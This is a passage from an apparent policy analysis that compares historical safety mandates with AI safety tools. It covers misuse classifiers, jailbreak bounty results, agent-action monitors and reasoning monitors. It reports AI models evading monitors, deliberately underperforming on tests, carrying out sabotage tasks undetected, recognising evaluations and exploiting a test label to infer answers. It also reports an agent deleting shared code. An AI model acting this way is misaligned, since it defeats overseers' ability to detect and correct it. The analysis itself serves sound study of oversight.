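Antilock brakes continued to improve abroad. By 1987 about 4.5% of trucks and tractors (the vehicles that pull trailers) in Western Europe had them. Fleets and manufacturers there reported one or two component failures per 1,000 vehicles per month. In October 1991 several European countries made the brakes compulsory on new models of the heaviest vehicles. The same year, Congress told NHTSA to consider new rules for truck braking.

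By then, NHTSA was collecting the evidence the court had found missing. Between 1988 and 1993 it followed 200 tractors and 50 trailers with antilock brakes in ordinary commercial use, along with similar vehicles without them. Over two years the tractors covered almost 40 million miles and needed 19 replacements of major antilock components. Maintenance cost about a twentieth of a cent per mile.

False alarms remained common. Mechanics had to reset the system on 84 of the 200 tractors, usually after a warning light came on for no reason they could find. One supplier's system accounted for 61% of these warnings and another's for 18%, and both suppliers later modified their designs. The American Trucking Associations replied that one of its members had recorded six to thirteen times as many repairs as the study implied. NHTSA suspected that the member had counted minor adjustments as repairs,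 but it hadn't seen the records.

A later survey found that in the 13 fleets that kept maintaining the brakes, 97% of the original test tractors still had a working system. In three fleets that had stopped maintaining them, two-thirds of the systems didn't work. The Federal Highway Administration therefore planned a companion rule that would require operators to keep the brakes working. A law that requires companies to install a safety tool but not to keep it in use may achieve little.

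Unlike the first standard, the 1995 rule specifically required antilock brakes. NHTSA concluded that ensuring good antilock performance through road tests alone would take many tests, at different speeds and loads and on different surfaces, and would cost manufacturers too much. It instead defined an antilock system broadly, as one that senses how the wheels are turning and adjusts the brakes in response, and added one road test for tractors. Truckers and a maker of a rival braking device would have preferred a test of results, which they thought would leave more room for invention. The new rule also no longer required such aggressive brakes, so a truck whose antilock system failed still had ordinary brakes.

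The device had also become much cheaper. NHTSA first estimated that the rule would add about $2,900 to the price of a tractor, but reduced the estimate to $857 after taking apart three manufacturers' systems and pricing every component. Operators had quoted $1,200 to $1,500 in 1975, when general prices were about a third as high.

The American Trucking Associations asked for a phase-in by share of vehicles, from 25% in 1996 to 100% in 1999, so that fleets could try different systems. NHTSA thought this would cause needless delay, because six of the seven major American truck makers had already announced that antilock brakes would be standard on some or all of their tractors. It phased in the rule by type of vehicle instead. Tractors came first, in March 1997, because they were fairly uniform and would benefit most. Trailers and other air-braked trucks and buses followed in 1998, and vehicles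 with hydraulic brakes in 1999.

The benefits were probably smaller than NHTSA had hoped when it predicted that the brakes would prevent 320 to 506 deaths a year. In *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers*, Allen (2010) compared crashes that antilock brakes might prevent with crashes they should not affect. He estimated that the brakes reduced all police-reported crashes of tractor-trailers by 3% and fatal crashes by 2%, though the estimate for fatal crashes was too small to distinguish from chance. Jackknifing fell sharply, but in fatal crashes trucks with antilock brakes rear-ended other vehicles more often. Allen notes that he may have underestimated the benefit, because some older tractors already had antilock brakes and the brakes on some newer tractors may have been broken.

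NHTSA kept the requirement, and its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011) rejected a petition to remove it. The agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2009) had shortened the permitted stopping distance for nearly all new tractors to 250 feet, close to the 245 feet that caused so much trouble in 1975, though the test conditions differ.

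This history gives some support to waiting for a tool to mature. Antilock brakes became cheap and reliable without an American mandate, partly because European fleets had bought them. But that took about two decades, and it might have taken less time if NHTSA had begun in 1975 with a few hundred closely monitored trucks.

### Airbags

In 1969, the government first proposed requiring passive restraints, such as airbags and self-fastening seat belts, which protect people in a crash even if they do nothing. Car makers argued that airbags were expensive and unproven, and the major domestic and foreign manufacturers challenged the rule in court. In 1972, Judge Peck's court upheld most of the rule but found that NHTSA hadn't specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The court also told the agency to reconsider its timetable if the devices needed more development. Judge Ely later quoted that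 instruction against NHTSA in the truck case.

As an interim measure, NHTSA let car makers fit an interlock, which prevented the car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Most manufacturers chose it for their 1974 models because it was cheaper than an airbag. Drivers hated it, partly because of false positives: a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In 1974 Congress banned compulsory interlocks and gave itself the power to veto future rules on passive restraints. The unpopularity of the cheap substitute therefore made it harder to require airbags, which were the better device.

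The policy then changed with almost every new Secretary of Transportation. One suspended the requirement in 1976 in favour of a voluntary trial. His successor restored it in 1977, with a phase-in from the 1982 model year. This version was challenged in court from both sides. Some challengers wanted no mandate, while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his allies wanted an earlier one. The court upheld the rule in 1979 in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, but the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981, reasoning that car makers planned to meet the requirement almost entirely with automatic belts, which owners could easily detach.

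In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified this decision. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. A government therefore has to give reasons for dropping a safety mandate, just as it does for imposing one. The ruling is consistent with the truck-brake case, which NHTSA lost because it ignored evidence that the device was failing.

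The rule that followed in 1984 applied to a growing share of the cars each company built: 10% in the 1987 model year, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and all from 1990. Manufacturers could start with the models easiest to change and learn from those before changing the rest. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed strict enough seat-belt laws, but they didn't. Manufacturers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags until Congress required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

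The most serious fault appeared after airbags had become common. NHTSA's test required them to protect an average-sized man without a seat belt in a 30-mile-per-hour crash, so manufacturers made them inflate forcefully. In minor crashes, this force could kill a child or a short driver sitting close to the wheel. NHTSA counted more than 290 such deaths from 1990 to 2008, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before 1998.

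NHTSA kept the airbag mandate and changed the test. In 1997 it let manufacturers use less powerful airbags, and in 2000 it added tests with dummies representing children and small women. It estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. That total made airbags, despite their lethal fault, much easier to defend than truck antilock brakes had been in 1978, when nobody could show how many accidents the brakes had prevented.

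### Positive train control

Positive train control stops a train automatically if it is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had called for something like it since about 1970, but the railroads objected to the cost. In September 2008, a commuter train whose engineer had been texting ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress passed a law requiring the system by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

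In a conventional cost-benefit analysis in 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration calculated that train control's costs over 20 years would be about 20 times its safety benefits. The agency still issued the rule because Congress required it to.

The railroads had to add train control to a network already in use, which required equipment on thousands of locomotives and along tens of thousands of miles of track, digital maps of the lines, and software to connect it all. They also faced problems that no railroad could solve by spending more on its own trains. American railroads run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives had to work with another's signals. The railroads also had to obtain radio frequencies, and in 2013 a federal review of the effects on historic and tribal sites held up the installation of thousands of antennas.

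By 2015 most railroads were far from meeting the deadline for installing train control. They warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers and some chemicals if the deadline stood, and in October Congress extended it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain milestones. So many railroads were late that the original deadline was hardly enforceable. But the delay had also left passengers unprotected when an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight people. The train had entered a curve at about twice the speed limit, and investigators concluded that train control would have prevented the derailment.

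The railroads finished in December 2020, with the system operating on all 57,536 route miles the law covered. Estimates of the total cost to freight and passenger railroads are around $15 billion. The milestones probably helped, because they gave the government something to enforce before the final deadline.

### Table-saw brakes

Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, invented a table saw that detects when its blade touches skin. The blade carries a small electrical signal. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a block of aluminium springs into the teeth, stopping the blade within a few thousandths of a second. The user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger. The established manufacturers didn't take up the invention, and Gass and his partners founded SawStop to sell their own saws.

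In 2003 they asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require such protection on all table saws. The commission published a proposed rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. Like the first truck standard, the proposal specified a result. A probe approaching the blade at one metre per second could be cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. The commission's staff estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly through fewer amputations.

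Manufacturers objected that SawStop owned the patents, so if only its technology could meet the rule, competitors would have to pay whatever it asked or leave the market. The objection became stronger in 2017, when a federal trade body blocked imports of a competing Bosch saw because it infringed SawStop's patents. In 2024, SawStop promised to give up a key patent if the rule took effect, but manufacturers replied that other patents would still block them.

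They also objected to the price. The staff expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, which would hurt hobbyists and small builders most. Each false alarm may cost the owner another $100 or more, because very wet wood or a piece of metal can trigger the brake, which ruins the blade and uses up a cartridge. SawStop's saws let users switch the protection off before cutting such materials.

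The commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, more than twenty years after the petition. Saws with the brake are still sold, so people who want the protection can buy it. But employees and students generally use whatever saw their employer or school has bought.

### How the four compare

| Device | Main objections | Early failures | Schedule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck antilock brakes | Unreliable; $1,200–$1,500 per vehicle | 48–65% faulty in company checks | 1975 for nearly all new vehicles; later by vehicle type, 1997–1999 | Struck down in 1978, required again in 1995 |
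| Airbags | Expensive and unproven | More than 290 deaths from inflation | 10%, 25%, 40%, then 100% of cars | Required and redesigned |
| Train control | Cost about 20 times the estimated benefit | Mostly missed deadlines | 2015, extended to 2018 and 2020 | Completed in 2020 |
| Table-saw brakes | One company's patents; price of cheap saws | Ruined blades after false alarms | None adopted | Proposal withdrawn |

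Industry objected to the cost of all four devices, but cost doesn't explain which ones became compulsory. Train control was required even though it had by far the worst ratio of costs to benefits, while the saw brake had a favourable ratio and wasn't required. Congress acted within weeks of a single train crash that killed 25 people, but thousands of separate hand injuries every year never produced the same pressure. If AI follows this pattern, a visible disaster will do more to bring about a mandate than a good cost estimate, and the resulting law may set a deadline that engineers can't meet.

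Ownership also mattered, because no single company controlled antilock brakes or airbags as fully as SawStop controlled its brake. Patents may be a smaller obstacle for frontier developers, who mostly build their own classifiers. But a law modelled closely on one developer's system would invite the same complaint from its rivals.

The truck brakes also show why it matters what happens when a tool fails. In 1975 a broken antilock system could leave a truck more dangerous than before, because the truck still had stronger front brakes. In 1995 a broken system left the truck with ordinary brakes. A misuse classifier poses the 1975 problem if a developer releases a more dangerous model because it trusts the classifier to contain it. If the developer would have released the same model anyway, a broken classifier leaves the model running as it would have without one. A regulator should therefore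 ask what the developer would have released without the tool.

### Steamboats, and the limits of comparison

Lawyers already use this kind of history to argue about AI. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, compares California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047, with three steamboat laws. Congress passed the first in 1838, after the *Moselle*'s boilers exploded and left about 150 people dead or missing. The law required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe", and local judges who knew little about boilers chose the inspectors. An 1852 law added specific tests, and licences for pilots and engineers. But enforcement stayed local, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, which was overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress didn't create a central inspection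 service until the third law, in 1871.

The note concludes that AI laws should be specific and that an expert central agency should enforce them. Its case for expertise is persuasive, but its case for specific rules is weaker because it also discusses Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. That very specific rule became absurd when lighter cars replaced the heavy steam engines its drafters had in mind. These examples don't show whether AI more closely resembles the *Sultana* case, which supporters of regulation can cite, or the red flag case, which opponents can cite.

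The four modern cases have a similar weakness, because we look at them knowing how they ended. All four devices turned out to work, which a regulator in 1975 couldn't have known. A list of famous devices also leaves out those that never improved and were forgotten, and those that companies adopted without opposition, which produced few court opinions. The cases can therefore show how a mandate might go wrong, but not how often early mandates succeed.

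AI safety tools also differ from these devices in ways that affect both sides of the argument. An antilock brake has a fixed specification, and once it works on a truck, it should keep working with maintenance. A classifier that works on one model may fail on the next, and people who want to misuse the model will search for ways around it, whereas road conditions don't adapt to defeat brakes. But a developer can replace a faulty classifier on a hosted model within weeks, while many cars with the dangerous early airbags stayed on the road for years after the redesign.

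Evidence is also harder to collect for AI. NHTSA could follow 200 tractors for two years, and Allen could later compare thousands of crashes. Disasters caused by AI misuse have so far been too rare to study this way.

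## Measured cost and error rates of AI safety tools

A developer can measure how much computing power a misuse classifier uses, how many harmless requests it blocks and how often testers get past it. Anthropic has published these figures for two generations of classifier. The figures are easy to misread because some percentages that look comparable are shares of different quantities.

### How a classifier learns from written rules

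A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives help it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field, so it effectively gives the user a model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to stop universal jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

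Training starts with a list of rules in ordinary English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the chemical weapons version, the rules forbid some subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permit others, such as school chemistry and common medicines. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers on each subject. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds harmless examples from contractors and trains another language model to tell dangerous examples from harmless ones.

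The first generation used two such classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. The second classifier repeatedly estimated whether the whole answer would be harmful and cut it off if the estimate passed a threshold. In a test on 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, the system let harmful material through before the cut-off 1.17% of the time.

Including the list of permitted subjects made the classifiers over 40% better at stopping attacks, according to Sharma and colleagues. The list helped because they set the threshold to keep false positives below a fixed limit. A classifier that flags school chemistry as weapons-related needs a looser threshold to stay within that limit, and so lets more attacks through.

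### The first generation

Anthropic set its prototype classifier to catch as much as possible, and the classifier refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten forbidden questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. One apparent success exploited a mistake in how engineers had installed the classifier, which a law covering only the classifier's accuracy would not address.

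The improved version from January 2025 covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic built it from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used it to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant.

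The false-positive rate also depends on how much the classifier has to cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of rules, the rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. A legislature that requires classifiers to block more subjects should expect them to block more harmless requests too.

An error rate averaged over all users understates how often chemists are wrongly flagged. The chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a standard exam set, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. They blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer questions at the same level of protection, but they use more computing power.

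Sharma and colleagues estimated that adding classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running it by 23.7%. They based this on Anthropic's prices for reading and writing text and on 1,000 real exchanges. The average request in that sample was about 30 times as long as the answer, so most of the extra cost came from reading requests a second time. The increase would be different for a service whose users send short questions and want long answers.

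In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It points out that participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker couldn't do, and that Anthropic would normally have updated the classifiers as weaknesses appeared. Both points are fair, but the prototype had resisted attack for two months, while a larger group broke its successor in less than a week, so a clean test result may depend as much on the testers as on the tool.

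### The second generation

Testers later found weaknesses in the first design, partly because it judged requests and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but used 50% more computing power.

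They reduced the added compute by checking in two stages. The first check uses little compute, screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage, because a flag there only leads to the second check. In the final version, the first check is a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system as a whole refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the flagged exchanges went through.

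Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Computing used (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test requests | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in this table is a share of what the older classifiers used, whereas the 23.7% from 2025 is a share of what the guarded model used. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, which is the same kind of measure as the 23.7%. The overhead therefore seems to have fallen by more than the factor of seven that comparing 3.5% with 23.7% would suggest. But Opus 4.0 is more expensive to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and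 the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. A developer with a small, cheap model would pay a higher percentage for the same protection.

On a like-for-like comparison, the new system reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' table to 0.05%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of traffic flagged in a month-long trial in December 2025, when the new system judged real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one, which gave up some of that gain for lower cost and, apparently, better protection.

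The improvement in protection is less certain than the fall in cost. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final version and found one serious weakness. Because this is a single event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 requests, which is higher than the older system's rate. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

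Cunningham and colleagues thank several outside bodies for testing versions of these classifiers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the research organisation FAR.AI. The rates in the table, however, come from testing that Anthropic organised and graded. The cost and refusal figures are also Anthropic's, and an outsider would need access to its traffic to check them.

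### What a small error rate means at a large scale

If a service received one billion requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean about 500,000 refusals a day. If 1,000 of the requests were dangerous and the classifier caught 95% of them, only 950 of those refusals would be for dangerous requests.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged per day | Dangerous requests caught per day | Share of flags that are right |
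|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500,000 | 950 | about 0.2% |
| 0.38% | 3,800,000 | 950 | about 0.025% |

The classifier catches the same 950 dangerous requests at both rates, but about one flag in 530 is correct at the lower rate, compared with about one in 4,000 at the higher rate.

With dangerous requests this rare, requiring a tool to be "99.9% accurate" would not ensure that it catches any of them. A classifier that never flagged anything would classify 99.9999% of requests correctly and pass. The better classifier in the table classifies 99.95% correctly, so a slightly stricter standard would reject it and still accept the one that flags nothing. Requiring most flags to be correct would be too strict, since the false-positive rate would have to fall below about one in a million.

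A sensible standard would set separate limits for false positives and false negatives. It would also have to specify the test, as the truck brake ruling suggests, because the same classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of another.

The effect of a given flag rate also depends on what the law requires after each flag. If a person had to review each one for two minutes, 500,000 flags a day would occupy about 2,100 full-time reviewers, and 3.8 million would need nearly 16,000. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model costs far less than human review, but reporting every flagged user to the police would be indefensible at either rate.

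The classifier in this example also misses 50 dangerous requests a day. How much that matters depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a novice with full help from an AI completes each step 95% of the time. With the classifier in place and a jailbreak as good as their best tester's, their assumptions imply a success rate of 77% per step. The chance of finishing the project then falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The model probably overstates the classifier's protection, since it treats the steps as independent and real people can ask again when something goes wrong. But it explains why Anthropic concentrates more on universal jailbreaks than on single answers that slip through.

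### Monitoring what agents do

Monitoring an agent is harder than classifying misuse, because whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' mistakes, including a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. The company's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to.

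The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's test results for this two-stage classifier. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of missed cases in 1,000 invented examples of data theft from 1.8% to 5.7%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

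Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action can affect a large share of jobs, because an agent may take hundreds of actions in one job. If the errors were independent, a job with 100 actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block.

An outside test found much higher error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test's 128 scenarios, which cover routine maintenance such as cleaning up old code or restarting a service. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed. Even among the 160 actions that reached the third tier of checks, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. Another AI model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions as right or wrong, and people checked its labels.

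BestHub explains that the outside testers' 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The testers placed things the agent was allowed to touch beside similar things it wasn't, to find where the classifier makes mistakes. More than half the actions in their test should have been blocked, presumably a far higher share than in normal use. Their result is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, though Anthropic's figure is also a poor guide to how it handles ambiguous instructions. Because the failure rate depends so much on the test, a developer who could choose the test could report either number.

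The extra computing appears to be modest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes it as a small number of extra tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use) for each action, but gives no percentage. Anthropic has stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for these tokens.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) are useful only as long as models write down what matters. The latest measurements suggest that models are writing down less of it.

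When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

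*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's results from asking models to control how they wrote their reasoning. Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model without this control would struggle to hide anything, but having it isn't deception in itself.

OpenAI tested monitors that saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. The monitor it uses in practice sees both, and an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* says such monitors still work reliably. Seeing the actions helps because deleting a database, for example, leaves a record even if the model never wrote down a plan to do it. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as also finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability",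 meaning with the reasoning and actions together. Actions also reveal little when the model misbehaves by not trying hard enough.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that the danger may be limited to tasks the model can do without much reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that inference. The paper tested smaller models with published weights on questions that came with a hint. For two of the models, monitoring sometimes failed even though the model gave the hinted answer only when it reasoned in writing. Those models are far weaker than Astra, and following a hint is very different from sabotage, but the result shows that a monitor can miss the relevant part even when a model needs to reason in writing.

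OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater general ability, but others suspect design changes. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by a technique in Astra that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. They worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. If readable reasoning makes a model slower or less capable, developers have the same reason to abandon it as they have to leave out a classifier.

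A law that requires developers to monitor reasoning could therefore become harder to satisfy each year, even if the monitors improve. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests monitors on difficult physics questions, argues that researchers should measure the method's limits before oversight regimes depend on it. Results also vary widely between monitors. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested several on 193 pieces of correct reasoning. The best wrongly flagged two, or 1.04%, while another flagged 84.46%. These monitors looked for mistakes, not misconduct, so their error rates don't directly apply to monitors that look for misconduct. But a law that required only "a monitor" would allow a developer to use either one.

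The cost of AI safety measures is mostly unknown. OpenAI, for example, now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, but says only that this monitoring has a "significant compute cost".

### Marking AI-made content

Detection is much easier when the developer has marked the content. Google DeepMind's text watermark, SynthID, subtly shifts a model's choice of words in a pattern that software can look for. In 2024, the company published a live test on about 20 million Gemini answers. Users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally, so the watermark apparently did little harm to quality. It works less well on short or purely factual answers, which leave little choice of words, and thorough rewriting or translation weakens it.

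Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on style. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector it released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written samples and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, a school checking 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, would have caught 26 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 81 of the 900 written by pupils. OpenAI withdrew the detector after six months because of its low accuracy. Also in 2023, researchers at Stanford University tested seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the essays as AI-written.

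Those tests predate today's models and detectors, so the exact rates are out of date. The difference between the two methods should last longer, because a watermark gives the detector a specific signal to find. A duty to mark content therefore helps only with models whose developers comply, and the absence of a mark doesn't show who wrote a text.

### Evaluations that a model may recognise

Safety evaluations rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use, which fails if the model can tell the two apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and gives the model's awareness of being evaluated as one reason for caution.

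OpenAI looks for signs of this awareness in Astra's written reasoning, where the model sometimes discusses how someone will grade or monitor it. This method misses any test that the model recognises but doesn't mention. Since Astra reveals less in its reasoning than its predecessor did, a fall in this measure could mean either that it recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

Refusals can also make test results hard to interpret. In one test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as its expert benchmark, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get an upper limit, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI took the cautious view and kept its stronger safeguards. A law that set a passing score would need to specify how to count refusals.

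Tests also become obsolete, so a statute that named particular ones would quickly be out of date. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for this level of biological risk because models may have reached the limit of what the tests can measure. It has already retired two harder ones. In one of those, some earlier versions of the model had used a label left in the test's software to work out how many answers were correct. OpenAI based the provisional thresholds for three replacement tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting them was difficult.

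Independent evaluators can correct for a developer's bias, but only if they have enough time and access. The UK's AISI found Astra far better than earlier GPT models at working without written reasoning. According to the passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, AISI had limited time and could not rule out that Astra had seen some of the test material in training. It also could not finish testing whether Astra, working as an agent, could get past monitors in practice.

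## A deployed case: the misuse classifiers of Claude Fable 5

The launch of Claude Fable 5 offers some evidence of how customers and governments react to a classifier's mistakes, which testing can't show. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it knew would block many harmless requests. Within four days, it faced angry users and a government order that took the model offline. No law required the classifiers, so Anthropic was free to loosen or remove them until the government intervened.

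### A deliberately wide safety margin

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model with this level of capability, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software. Fable 5 was the first model of this class that anyone could use. A small group of partners received the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, without some of the safeguards.

According to Anthropic, the classifiers at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

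The biology classifier was by far the broadest. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, models of this class outperformed AI systems built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could separate the two uses precisely, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later explained that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

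The safety margin amounts to a lower threshold. Suppose that a classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and that 20 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous. These numbers are invented:

| Score at which the classifier blocks | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 900 |
| 20 | 0 | 6,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 catches four more dangerous requests and blocks 800 more harmless ones, or 200 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 20 catches the last two dangerous requests but blocks another 2,550 harmless ones for each. A developer would accept that many false alarms only if it thought a single miss could be catastrophic, which is how Anthropic describes misuse in biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the margin also helps against jailbreaks. An attacker who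 makes a dangerous request look slightly more innocent lowers its score, but perhaps not enough to get under a low threshold.

Anthropic's figure of 5% is the share of all sessions that led to a fallback. It is not a false-positive rate, because it includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag and averages over customers who never mention biology or security. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them led to a fallback, the overall share could still be below 5%, even though no biologist could use the model for work. Varin Khera, co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, treated the figure as a false-positive rate when he told SecurityWeek that his team had seen far more legitimate requests blocked than it implied.

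### What users complained about

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence of overblocking. It tested the model on eight sets of medical and biological questions before Anthropic revised the classifier. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 41.5% of questions about images of diseased tissue. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the four text-only sets.

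The refusals didn't closely follow the danger of the question, and a doctor could hardly have predicted which requests would get through. Of the licensing questions Fable 5 refused, 92.3% came from the exam's first stage, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. It also refused 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases, each of which listed a patient's symptoms and asked for ten possible diagnoses. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the refused cases more neutrally, it still refused 1,011 of them. It refused nearly every case in a group dominated by inherited metabolic disorders of childhood, but only about half of another group, where it mostly answered cases of autoimmune disease in adults. (The paper attributes this breakdown to the original wording, but the counts add up to the 1,011 refusals after rewording.) Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder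 of connective tissue, it answered two and refused one.

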